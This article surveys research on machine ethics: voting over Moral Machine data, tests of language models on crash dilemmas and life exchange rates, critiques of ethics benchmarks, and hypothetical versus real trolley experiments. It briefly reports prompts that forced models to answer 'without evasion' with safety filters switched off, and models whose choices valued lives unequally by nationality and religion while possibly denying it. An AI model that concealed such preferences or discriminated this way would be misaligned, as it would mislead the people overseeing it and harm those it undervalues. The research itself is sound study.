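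A stronger veto can rule out every option. If five voters accept only one policy and the other five accept only its rival, the approval-weighted veto excludes both. That result may be reasonable for a legislature, which can look for a third policy, but a car about to crash will take some course even if society has consented to none.

To apply the third ground, the researchers compared the remaining options in pairs. In each comparison, a voter sides with an option they accept over one they reject. If they reject both, they side with the one they prefer, and if they accept both, they don't take a side. An option stays in if a chain of wins or ties links it to every other option. If any options have unanimous acceptance, only those stay in.

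### The test on 137 countries

The researchers tried these methods on Moral Machine data, treating each of 137 countries as one voter with 24 learned weights. They held 60 votes, each on 100 randomly generated policies. A policy is also a list of weights, which describes how much each feature would count in a car's decisions. The table shows the number of votes in which each method let through at least one policy it should have excluded.

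| Method | Most countries reject the policy | A minority could block it | Not unanimous, though another policy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever at least half accept | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Basic veto | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Approval-weighted veto | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Approval-weighted veto, then pairwise comparisons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The basic veto allowed unpopular policies every time. In a typical vote, 28% of countries accepted the least popular policy it allowed, compared with 61% for the approval-weighted veto. Adding the pairwise comparisons left only policies that all 137 countries accepted.

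Even a simple majority threshold never let through a policy that a minority could have blocked, so the test gives no evidence that countries need the minority veto. But in 50 of the 319 cases where people judged chatbots' answers to ethical questions, the majority threshold let through an answer that a minority could have blocked.

In every Moral Machine vote, at least one of the 100 random policies was accepted by every country, which suggests that the countries' average preferences are quite similar. But visitors to the site never said which policies they would accept. The researchers inferred acceptance from the weights, for example by assuming that a country accepts the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that score highest for it.

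Using countries as voters also limits whom the veto can protect. Old people are a minority in every country, so if each country's average favours the young, no country will use its veto to protect them. To give old people a veto, researchers would have to count individuals as voters, or at least count age groups within each country as separate voters. They would also need many more answers from old people than the Moral Machine collected.

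## Putting the dilemmas to language models

Noothigattu and colleagues turned survey answers into an explicit list of 23 weights. A large language model has no such list, so researchers have to infer its decision rule from its answers to thousands of questions. The two main methods are to repeat the Moral Machine survey with a model in place of the visitors, and to estimate an *exchange rate*, the number of lives in one group that are worth one life in another, as inferred from the model's choices.

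### Turning pictures into text

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave the crash dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. A program generated 50,000 dilemmas by the Moral Machine's random method and described the two outcomes of each in words, as Case 1 and Case 2. Pedestrians who crossed against the signal, for example, were described as "flouting the law". GPT-4 answered only 10,000 of the dilemmas because of the cost.

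In the prompt, Takemoto asked the model which case was better for autonomous driving and told it to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto then discarded unclear answers and used the code from the human study to calculate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each feature.

The comparison with people is not exact, because most visitors to the Moral Machine looked only at icons, while a model always gets a written description. Visitors who opened the descriptions had stronger preferences. The text also describes illegal crossing more bluntly than a picture of a red light does. Both differences could make a model look more extreme than people even if it had learned their views perfectly.

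Refusals can also distort the results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a clear answer to about 95% of the dilemmas, PaLM 2 to nearly all of them, and a version of Llama 2 to about 80%. Takemoto left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never gave a clear answer. Discarding refusals is harmless only if the model would have answered the missing dilemmas in the same way as the rest. Suppose a model answers 80% of the age dilemmas and spares the younger group in three quarters of those. If it had answered every age dilemma, it might have spared the younger group in 60% to 80% of them, so the AMCE could be between 0.2 and 0.6.

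Other researchers try to prevent refusals. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told 14 models to answer trolley problems "without evasion", ended each problem with "You must answer", and switched off safety filters where they could. This fills the gaps in the data, but refusing was the only way a model could decline to choose between the groups. Bigman and Gray found that most people decline to choose when a survey gives them that option.

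### Measuring the distance from people

Takemoto summarised each model's nine effects in a single number. If the nine effects are the coordinates of a point, the distance *D* between the model's point and the human one is:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here *m* stands for the model's effects and *h* for the worldwide human effects. If a model's effect is 0.3 higher than the human effect for species, 0.4 lower for law and the same for the other seven features, *D* is 0.5.

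A model that answered at random would have nine effects of zero, so its distance from people would depend only on the human effects. With those effects rounded to one decimal place, the distance is 1.1 or 1.2. A model with a greater distance resembles people less than one that answers at random.

The distance treats a preference that is too strong the same as one that is too weak. This matters because the human figures are averages over people who disagree. The human effect for species is about 0.6, but a visitor who always saved humans over pets would have an effect of 1. A model with an effect of 0.9 is about 0.3 from the average but may be close to many individual visitors. Researchers who call models more rigid than people are comparing a single model with the average of millions of people.

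### Results for 52 models

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, which answered between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas each, depending on the cost. The table gives some of their results, with the coin added for comparison.

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (versions from 2023 and 2024) | 0.6–0.8 |
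| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.7–0.8 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9–1.0 |
| Coin toss | 1.1–1.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion parameters | 1.2–1.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | about 2.0 |

Most models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. GPT-4's effects for both features were above 0.9, so it spared the humans, or the larger group, more than 95% of the time. But the two Gemma 2 models in the table had an effect of −0.4 for number, so they spared the smaller group about 70% of the time.

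The models' choices differed most clearly from people's when the dilemmas involved personal features or set passengers against pedestrians. GPT-4 spared women about 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the Moral Machine's visitors. GPT-4o spared the younger group only about 60% of the time, compared with 75%. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus reversed three human preferences, favouring people of lower status, less fit people and passengers. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggested that models learn from their training data principles about protecting vulnerable people, and apply them too rigidly. That might explain the results on fitness and status, but not the preference for passengers.

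Updates could reverse a model's preferences. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash spared passengers 85% of the time, an effect of −0.7 for pedestrians over passengers. A later version spared pedestrians 85% of the time, an effect of +0.7. Newer versions were not reliably closer to people. The distance for Llama's model with 8 billion parameters doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a manufacturer would have to repeat the test after every update.

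### Whether larger models agree more with people

Researchers measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Among the open models, whose sizes are public, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger models tended to be closer to people, with a moderate rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. The median distance was 1.2 for all open models but 0.9 for those with more than 10 billion parameters, the same as for the proprietary models.

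In January 2026, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* examined this relationship in 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Each answered 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. The best-fitting curve was a power law, in which the distance *D* is proportional to the size *S* raised to a small negative power:

D ∝ S^−0.10

Making a model ten times larger multiplies the distance by 10^−0.10, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger, since 2^10 is 1,024. In one version of the analysis, the average distance is about 1.4 for a model with one billion parameters, 1.1 for ten billion and 0.7 for a trillion. On average, then, a model needs roughly ten billion parameters before its answers resemble people's more than coin flips do.

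Model size accounts for only half of the variation in log distance from people. Distances varied especially widely among the smaller models, and the 2024 study had already found exceptions within single model families. In the Llama 3.2 series, for instance, the 1-billion-parameter model was closer to people than the 3-billion-parameter one.

Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, and reasoning made a larger difference in small models. The fitted estimates imply that it reduces the distance by about 30% at one billion parameters and 9% at a hundred billion. After accounting for size, newer models were no closer than older ones, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

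These results don't prove that size itself causes the agreement. Companies usually train larger models on more data and with more computing power, and the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates. The study also measured agreement with a worldwide average that comes mostly from visitors in Western countries, which may or may not be the right target.

### Mistakes, moral instructions and languages

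An AMCE shows which group a model spares but not why. PaLM 2 tended to save the smaller group; its AMCE for number was about −0.3. When Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often answered, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people." It gave the same reason when both groups were the same size. A model's stated reason is not always why it made the choice, but these answers suggest that PaLM 2 may have miscounted rather than preferred small groups. Miscounting and a preference for small groups would produce the same AMCE but require different corrections.

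Answers also change with the moral instructions in the prompt. Ding and colleagues put 27 trolley cases to their 14 models under ten moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism, fairness and loyalty to family, and compared the 3,780 answers with millions of votes on a website of absurd trolley problems. The models' answers were closest to the votes when they were prompted to reason from altruism, fairness or virtue, and diverged more when they were prompted to consider family, the law or their own interests. Some of this is the models following instructions, but it means that whoever writes a product's hidden instructions can change its answers to group dilemmas without retraining the model.

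Language may have a similar effect. Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2024) put dilemmas inspired by the Moral Machine to 19 models in 112 languages. According to Ding and colleagues, the models' agreement with people drifted and their answers were inconsistent, but translation problems and the models' weaker command of moral vocabulary in less common languages limited the study. A mistranslation can change a model's answer in a way that looks like a different moral preference.

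Even an accurately measured difference between languages is hard to interpret. For example, a model's preference for saving more lives might be weakest in Japanese, as it was among the Moral Machine's Japanese visitors. The model could be reproducing the views of Japanese speakers or misreading the Japanese text. To tell which, researchers would need human answers in each language and a check that the model got the facts of each case right.

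Training a model for another purpose can also change its answers to the dilemmas. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, one to play as a self-interested person would and the other to play like someone who also asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

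Both versions then approved of self-driving cars that save the larger number of people, but the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be at risk in it, much like participants in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues. The other version's answers did not depend on who the passengers were. Neither version had trained on dilemmas about cars.

### How to calculate an exchange rate

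Moral Machine tests compare types of people but don't show how many lives of one type a model would trade for another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimated these exchange rates from a long series of pairwise choices. Each prompt briefly described two states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". To estimate exchange rates, each description combined a quantity with a group, such as a number of lives in a particular country.

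Models sometimes choose an option because of its position. In close cases, GPT-4o tended to pick the option labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the one labelled B. The researchers therefore asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and pooled the answers. A model that always picks A then counts as choosing each option half the time, which they interpreted as indifference. They supported this interpretation by showing that pooling the two orders made the choices much easier to predict.

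They then fitted a utility to each option. Because a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

As in the voting model for cars, Φ turns a difference in utility into a probability. If two options' average utilities differ by 0.5 and their variances add up to 1, the model picks the option with the higher average about 69% of the time.

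The last step is to fit a curve that relates the utility of saving people in a group to their number, *N*:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Because the curve is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of utility, so the hundredth life adds much less than the second. If, for example, the curve is ln *N* + 0.5 for the first group and ln *N* for the second, one life in the first group has a utility of 0.5, since ln 1 is 0. The second group reaches the same utility when ln *N* = 0.5, which is at *e* to the power 0.5, or about 1.65 lives. Likewise, a hundred lives in the first group are worth about 165 in the second.

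The exchange rate is the same at every quantity only if both curves have the same slope *a*. If the second group's curve were 0.8 ln *N*, one life in the first group would be worth 1.87 in the second, but a hundred lives would be worth about 590, or 5.9 each. Anyone publishing an exchange rate has to state the quantities it applies to or average over them.

The slope also affects how to interpret a large rate. When two curves share a slope, *a*, the rate is *e* raised to the power of the gap between them divided by *a*. A gap of 0.5 gives a rate of 1.65 when *a* is 1 but 7.4 when *a* is 0.25. A flat curve means the model's choices barely respond to the number of people saved, so it takes many extra lives to offset even a mild lean towards one group. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from strong favouritism, a flat curve, or some of both.

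### Nationality and religion

In GPT-4o's choices, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Lives in the United States also ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. In a similar comparison of religions, about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues noted that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked directly, and that the pattern appeared only across many comparisons.

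A driver or doctor who acted on these results would be discriminating in a way few people would defend. The results are for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so they don't show how models from late 2026 would answer.

The researchers checked whether superficial changes affected GPT-4o's utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

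These checks support the general method more than the figures for nationality. The outcomes in the study ranged from receiving ten dollars to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so two sets of utilities can correlate almost perfectly even if they rank the countries in a different order.

### When the task changes

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested a more substantial change by varying the task the model performs when it chooses. They asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and also with no task. They set the task in one line before the question and, in another line after it, told the model to reason within that task. The model could then write up to 768 tokens (pieces of words) before choosing. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

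One of their experiments repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes, including averting one death or adding a year of life in each of seven world regions. Each model made 122,500 choices, comparing every pair of outcomes ten times in each order under all five conditions.

The broad ranking of all 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Rankings within the human-life category were less stable. For the two tasks that differed most, the correlation averaged 0.71 across the models, the lowest of any category, and was only 0.42 for the Qwen model. About 61% of all outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two tasks.

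To study exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's under each of five tasks, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. When they compared outcomes about human life with receiving a million dollars, the figure was 1.84.

Some of the gap would appear even if the task made no difference, because the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest. The ratios also become unstable when a utility is close to zero. They compare the utilities of fixed outcomes, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated the number of lives at which two curves meet. If the rates from that calculation shifted by a similar factor, a rate of 1.65 could reverse between a news article and a Reddit post, while a rate of ten would shrink but keep its direction. GPT-4o was not among the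 five models, so the experiment doesn't directly retest the nationality figures.

A companion experiment provides better evidence that the effect is more than noise. The same five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. Changing the task significantly altered the choices of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters in 37% of comparisons. The figure was 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness setting, about what chance would produce.

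The more capable models were generally more sensitive to the task. In the utility experiment, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's comparisons between tasks showed a significant change in rank, compared with 12% for the smallest Llama model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, its choices for six of the seven regions ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none under the other three conditions.

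These shifts have at least two possible explanations. The task may change what the model favours, or the model may be predicting what a reader expects from a Reddit post or an essay. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two. Either way, someone who wants to know how a model will choose in a hospital or a newsroom should test it on tasks from that setting. Asking the question without a task does not give a neutral result, because the rankings it produced were among the most unusual of the five.

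### When two questions give different answers

Even when the task stays the same, a model's answers may not fit any single set of utilities. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights, flats and hotels in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a customer's preferences to a model and asked both how much the customer would pay for a single item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

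If a customer would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another, and both cost $200, then the second room needs a $50 discount to be as attractive as the first. A model's answers about the rooms' value and the discount should agree in this way. Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 such questions 15 times each, which let them distinguish lasting contradictions from random variation.

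Each model's answers to the two kinds of question showed a statistically significant contradiction in 42% to 88% of comparisons. Many contradictions were small. The best-fitting dollar values had a typical error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, but 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

The result concerns hotel rooms rather than lives, and the models were estimating what a customer wanted. It still matters for exchange rates because Mazeika and colleagues relied on a single kind of question. They found that their largest models rarely gave circular answers, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. This shows that the pairwise choices are consistent with one another, but not that a model whose choices imply a rate of 1.65 would answer "1.65" if someone asked how many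 lives in the second group equal one in the first. If the two answers differed, that wouldn't show which one, if either, predicts what the model would do.

### Separating preferences from errors

Poor planning can also lead a model to choose something other than what its choices generally favour. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate preferences from poor planning in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They tested three open models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, on money and environmental outcomes.

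In one of three games, the model and a partner each receive ten tokens a round and decide how many to contribute to a common fund. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one in total to the two players. If a model contributes little, it may be giving little weight to its partner's payoff, or it may be failing to account for later rounds.

The researchers therefore estimated the model's preferences together with five ways of departing from them: choosing inconsistently among good options, giving less weight to later rounds, looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous move, and choosing at random. One of the preferences was the share of weight the model gives to its partner's money rather than its own. A share of one half means the model weighs both players' money equally, and zero means it counts only its own.

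They estimated the same preferences from 15 questionnaires, ten established and five of their own design, which ask the model to divide money or choose between fixed outcomes. On the questionnaires, all three models gave the partner a share of about one half, but in all three games the share was close to zero.

Poor planning cannot explain this gap. Abels and colleagues found that even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted. The models' behaviour was not simply erratic either, since preferences estimated from one game helped to predict choices in the others. The questionnaires seem to have missed something that the games had in common.

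Exchange rates between lives come from questionnaire-style evidence. The experiment involved tokens and different models, so it does not show that those rates are wrong. But it gives a reason to doubt that a model that looks even-handed in pairwise choices would be even-handed when pursuing an objective of its own, such as finishing a delivery on time.

### Answers and conduct

In one of the trolley cases that Ding and colleagues used, you can pull a lever to save five people by sacrificing yourself. Every model chose to pull it, but only 38% of the votes on the website were for doing so. Neither the models nor the voters risked anything by answering, but the voters could at least imagine what they would lose.

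All of these tests record a model's written replies to descriptions. Even the games were played in text, with worthless tokens and a scripted partner. A system that controls a vehicle must first detect the people, then estimate the chance of hitting each of them and act while the situation is changing. Other software may check or overrule its choice. A model could answer as most people in a survey do and still steer into a child its sensors had missed, or it could give objectionable answers but never have the authority to act on them.

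To observe how a model acts, researchers would have to give it control of a simulated car or hospital schedule, let it find out for itself who was at risk, and record what it did. They would also need cases with a safe way out, because a model that always chooses between two victims when given only those options may not look for a way to spare both.

Speed is another obstacle to letting language models act on their answers. As bin Ahmad and Takemoto point out, a car has to decide within milliseconds, which rules out the large models whose answers are closest to people's. Smaller models would be more practical, but the answers of many were no closer to people's than random choices would be.

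## Whether agreement with people shows that a machine is ethical

Suppose that a self-driving car chose as most Moral Machine visitors did in every dilemma. It would get full marks on a benchmark that used their answers as its key. LaCroix argues that this score would not show that the car was ethical. His argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones.
2. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no clear answer.
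3. Researchers who use dilemmas as benchmarks therefore need a substitute for correct answers, and they use the answers that most people gave in a survey.
4. What most people choose does not settle what is right.
5. The score therefore measures how closely the machine agrees with a sample of people.

To illustrate step 1, LaCroix uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test image-recognition programs. These labels can be wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, cite an estimate that widely used datasets have errors in 3.3% of their labels on average. Researchers can correct such an error by looking at the photograph again. If most people surveyed would spare a doctor over a homeless person, researchers have no similar way to check the answer and can only argue about whether the public is right.

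Step 4 is the familiar point that a description of what people do or think does not by itself imply what anyone ought to do. In a society where most people approved of racial segregation, a survey-based benchmark would give full marks to a machine that segregated people by race. Opinions also change. If 55% of people favour one option this year and 45% do next year, a machine that always picks that option will be scored as right this year and wrong next year.

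Step 2 is less secure. LaCroix writes that dilemmas have no right answer "by design", but Foot thought her tram driver should steer towards the one man, and she relied on her readers agreeing. LaCroix also says in a footnote that dilemmas could validate machines if people had already established that, for example, utilitarianism was the correct moral theory. That could not be true if dilemmas had no right answers. His argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody has established the answers. That claim is plausible for a choice between a child and an old man but may not hold for every group dilemma.

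### What philosophers learn from a dilemma

LaCroix thinks engineers have misunderstood what thought experiments are for. On his conditional reading, a principle drawn from trolley cases explains the intuitions of people who judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, but the thought experiment cannot show that people who judge them alike are mistaken.

LaCroix compares trolley cases with examples of the kind the philosopher Edmund Gettier described in 1963, in which people have a justified, true belief but do not seem to know the thing they believe. For example, someone might read the correct time from a clot that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. LaCroix argues that if all philosophers firmly defined knowledge as justified true belief, they would say that this person knows the time, and the example would refute nothing. He concludes that we learn more about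 philosophers than about knowledge from such examples.

This is more sceptical than his case against benchmarks requires. A person can treat a widely shared intuition as some evidence about right and wrong without taking it to settle the question. How good the evidence is depends on what the intuition responds to, and trolley cases give some cause for concern. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people think it wrong to push the heavy man off the footbridge, but permissible to drop him onto the track by using a switch to open a trapdoor. In both cases his body stops the trolley and he dies, so it is hard to see why the trapdoor should matter morally.

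The philosopher Shelley Kagan suspects that any principle that matched all of people's verdicts on trolley cases would be full of distinctions that seem morally irrelevant. If he is right, designers should also distrust their own verdicts on particular car crashes, because these are so similar to trolley cases. They could start from more general judgments, such as that it is worse to kill many people than few, or that people in cars should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians. On this pessimistic view, engineers can learn from trolley cases to be careful with their intuitions, but not how to program a car.

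Philosophers might still find a sound principle behind the verdicts. For example, if intending a death is worse than foreseeing one, the distinction probably matters for self-driving cars too, even though real crashes differ from trolley cases in many ways. But philosophers have not yet agreed on such a principle.

The pessimistic view is a further reason to doubt survey-based answer keys, but it does not discredit every survey result. Greene's trapdoor raises doubts about how people judge different ways of causing a death. But the Moral Machine's dilemmas were mostly about who should die, and its visitors preferred to save more people, which agrees with one of the general judgments that a pessimist would keep. General judgments can't supply a complete answer key either, because people disagree about some of them, including whether age should count.

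Other critics object that crash dilemmas are unlike the situations in which people formed their moral intuitions. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, think the most promising reply is that philosophers are interested in the contrast between two cases. If people consistently judge two equally unrealistic cases differently, the lack of realism does not explain the difference. They leave open whether this reply succeeds, but think it could in principle defend the Moral Machine, which also compares responses to many similar scenarios. This reply would not justify a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong separately, because such a benchmark does not compare answers between cases.

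### If there are no moral facts

An anti-realist, someone who denies that there are objective moral facts, might defend survey-based benchmarks by arguing that there is nothing else to measure. Social acceptance would then be the closest anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour, and the Moral Machine would be the right tool. LaCroix grants this, but his complaint is that researchers often think they are measuring ethics when they are measuring public opinion, and that the more a field relies on such a benchmark, the harder it becomes to notice the difference. He also worries that companies will call a car ethical because it scores well on trolley cases.

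Given this reply, the dispute is partly about how benchmarks are named, since one called "agreement with visitors to the Moral Machine" would not mislead anyone in the way LaCroix fears.

However, LaCroix did not need to concede so much. Denying that there are moral facts does not commit anyone to following the majority. An anti-realist who opposes racial discrimination can still oppose it after learning that most people support it. The claim that machines ought to do what the public accepts is itself a moral claim, which an anti-realist would have to defend like any other. The Moral Machine also measures acceptance imperfectly. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that a visitor who spares the women in a forced choice may still object to a car programmed to do so.

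LaCroix and Luccioni extend the argument to ethics benchmarks in general and conclude that a real one is impossible. A benchmark for ethics would require that moral facts exist and that researchers can know them. Philosophers dispute both. Some think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude, much as an exclamation does, and so is neither true nor false. Others, called error theorists, think that all moral claims are false because there are no objective values. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but they object that people who build ethics benchmarks take one without defending it.

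They add that a benchmark would fail even if everyone knew the moral facts, because no set of test cases can cover every situation a machine might meet. A chess program that responds badly to an unfamiliar position only loses a game, but a car that makes a similar mistake on the road may kill someone.

Neither argument shows that ethics benchmarks are impossible. The first shows that they rest on a disputed assumption, which might still be true. The second applies equally to a driving test, which covers a tiny fraction of the situations a driver will face. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee good driving, but the result is still informative, especially when a driver fails.

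LaCroix and Luccioni's practical proposal does not depend on either argument. They want researchers to stop calling systems ethical and to state which values a system matches, whose values they are, and in what context. A company might report that its model agrees with the majority of Moral Machine visitors in 80% of two-option crash dilemmas. Readers could then ask whether those visitors' views are a good guide. If the company called its model "80% ethical" instead, readers would not know whose views to question.

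### Dilemmas with clear answers

The weaker version of LaCroix's second step allows for test cases whose answers people have good reason to accept. LaCroix lists Bjørgen and colleagues among the researchers who use dilemmas as benchmarks, but they partly agree with him. They call the dilemmas of moral philosophy "less interesting" as benchmarks, because nobody expects a machine to compare ethical theories. They still suggest in their conclusion that such dilemmas could demonstrate a system's more advanced abilities. They find two other kinds of case more useful.

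Bjørgen and colleagues call choices that are easy for people but not for machines "common sense dilemmas", such as whether to bake cakes or kill people. Other examples come from an intensive care unit, where robots must not withhold pain medication or sacrifice a patient for organs. Nallur describes a medical program that learned general rules from example cases and was intended to find rules that trained biomedical ethicists would accept. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind.

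A group dilemma can also have a clear answer. If a car must either bruise one person or kill five others, hardly anyone would defend killing the five. LaCroix's argument does not rule out grading machines on such cases, because the answer does not depend on a narrow majority in a survey. A machine that fails such a case has a serious fault, but passing shows only minimal competence and does not make it any easier to grade the machine's choice between a child and an old man.

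The other kind of dilemma Bjørgen and colleagues discuss arises only for machines. Terrorists have driven hijacked lorries into crowds. An automated lorry could prevent this by taking control from the driver whenever it was about to hit people. But robbers could then stop any such lorry by standing in front of it, and overpower the driver. The software has to decide when to take control. Bjørgen and colleagues do not say which choices are correct in this case. They suggest that testers could learn from the software's choices which values it applies, which is useful when a manufacturer keeps the program secret.

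### Whether people do what they say

The answers in a survey-based key are also hypothetical. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested whether such answers predict what people do in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). They brought 192 students into a laboratory one at a time and showed them two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock after 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

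Of the students who imagined the situation, 66% said they would press the button, but 84% of those in the laboratory pressed it. All the students had also rated ten written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The ratings helped predict who said they would press the imaginary button, but did not significantly predict who pressed the real one. However, students in the laboratory who had approved more of sacrificing one person in the written dilemmas reported less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

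There are two reasons for caution. On average, the students in the laboratory said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely certain, however, and excluding the sceptics did not change the main results. The 83 students also imagined the mice soon after rating the written dilemmas, whereas the others came to the laboratory one to two weeks later. The shorter gap might have made the first group's answers more consistent.

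The psychologists Evans and Brandt pointed out that although the written dilemmas significantly predicted the imaginary choice and not the real one, the difference between the two relationships was not itself significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said their study had been too small to settle the matter. They still thought the ratings had little value for predicting real behaviour.

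Two other psychologists, Plunkett and Greene, objected that trolley research is mainly meant to explain why the same person judges two cases differently, not to predict which people will act. Bostyn and Roets replied that both questions are worth studying. They agreed that trolley dilemmas can be valuable without predicting behaviour, for example by revealing how people judge one another's moral character.

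Researchers also disagree about what counts as a real dilemma. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) noted in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared real and hypothetical trolley problems before the mouse experiment. In one of their studies, participants' decisions affected the distribution of donated meals to children. Bostyn and Roets replied that the children would not have received those meals without the experiment, so the participants were withholding a benefit rather than inflicting harm.

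A later experiment used real shocks and human victims. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and colleagues asked 794 participants whether to let two people receive a painful shock or to shock a third person instead. The victims were working with the experimenters. This time, participants' answers to traditional written dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. The victims' gender had no significant effect on the choices, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors had slightly favoured women.

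Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third changed their decision the second time, mostly to spread the harm more evenly. A benchmark that treats every dilemma as independent would record this as inconsistency, but the participants had a reason to change, because by the second choice some of the people involved had already received a shock and others had not.

For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley problems online four to five years earlier. In the new task, a trolley was heading towards bags of money, each of which stood for another participant's $1 bonus. Participants chose whether to pull a lever in 15 scenarios, knowing that one could be selected to determine real payments. Their old answers significantly predicted their new choices.

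Dickinson also included scenarios with a clearer answer, such as one where pulling the lever would destroy three bonuses to save one. Participants who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check a tempting but wrong answer, were less likely to make such choices. Dark personality traits such as psychopathy and sadism had been linked to choices in the hypothetical dilemmas, but the same link did not appear when the money was real.

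Together, the later experiments suggest that hypothetical answers can help predict which people are more likely to act, but can still give a wrong estimate of how many will. In the mouse experiment, a machine that matched the students' hypothetical answers would have let the five mice be shocked 34% of the time, compared with 16% for students who faced real mice. Whether this is a fault depends on the designer's goals, since a designer might reasonably prefer what people think is right on reflection to what they do with 20 seconds to decide.

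None of these experiments involved driving, and a shock or a lost dollar is very different from a death. Most decisions in ordinary traffic are about how fast to go or how much room to leave. Even if people's answers to crash dilemmas perfectly predicted what they would do in a crash, we would learn little from them about those everyday decisions.

### What dilemmas can still test

LaCroix accepts some uses of dilemmas in machine ethics, as long as researchers know what they are measuring and it represents what they care about. Several tests can meet these conditions without treating survey answers as the correct ones.

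Testers can look for bias by swapping the groups. They might put two men in a car's lane and two women in the next lane, then exchange the groups and keep everything else the same. A car that ignores sex should make the same manoeuvre both times, apart from random variation. Suppose that a tester runs 200 such pairs with these results:

| Result of the two runs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The car makes the same manoeuvre both times | 120 |
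| The car changes manoeuvre and spares the women both times | 70 |
| The car changes manoeuvre and spares the men both times | 10 |

If sex made no difference, the 80 pairs in which the manoeuvre changed should split about evenly between the men and the women. A split of 70 to 10 is far too uneven to be chance. The test relies on the moral standard that sex should not count, but the tester can state that standard openly and take it from the law, as in Germany. Where people disagree about the standard, as they do about age, the same test can measure a preference but cannot show that the preference is a fault.

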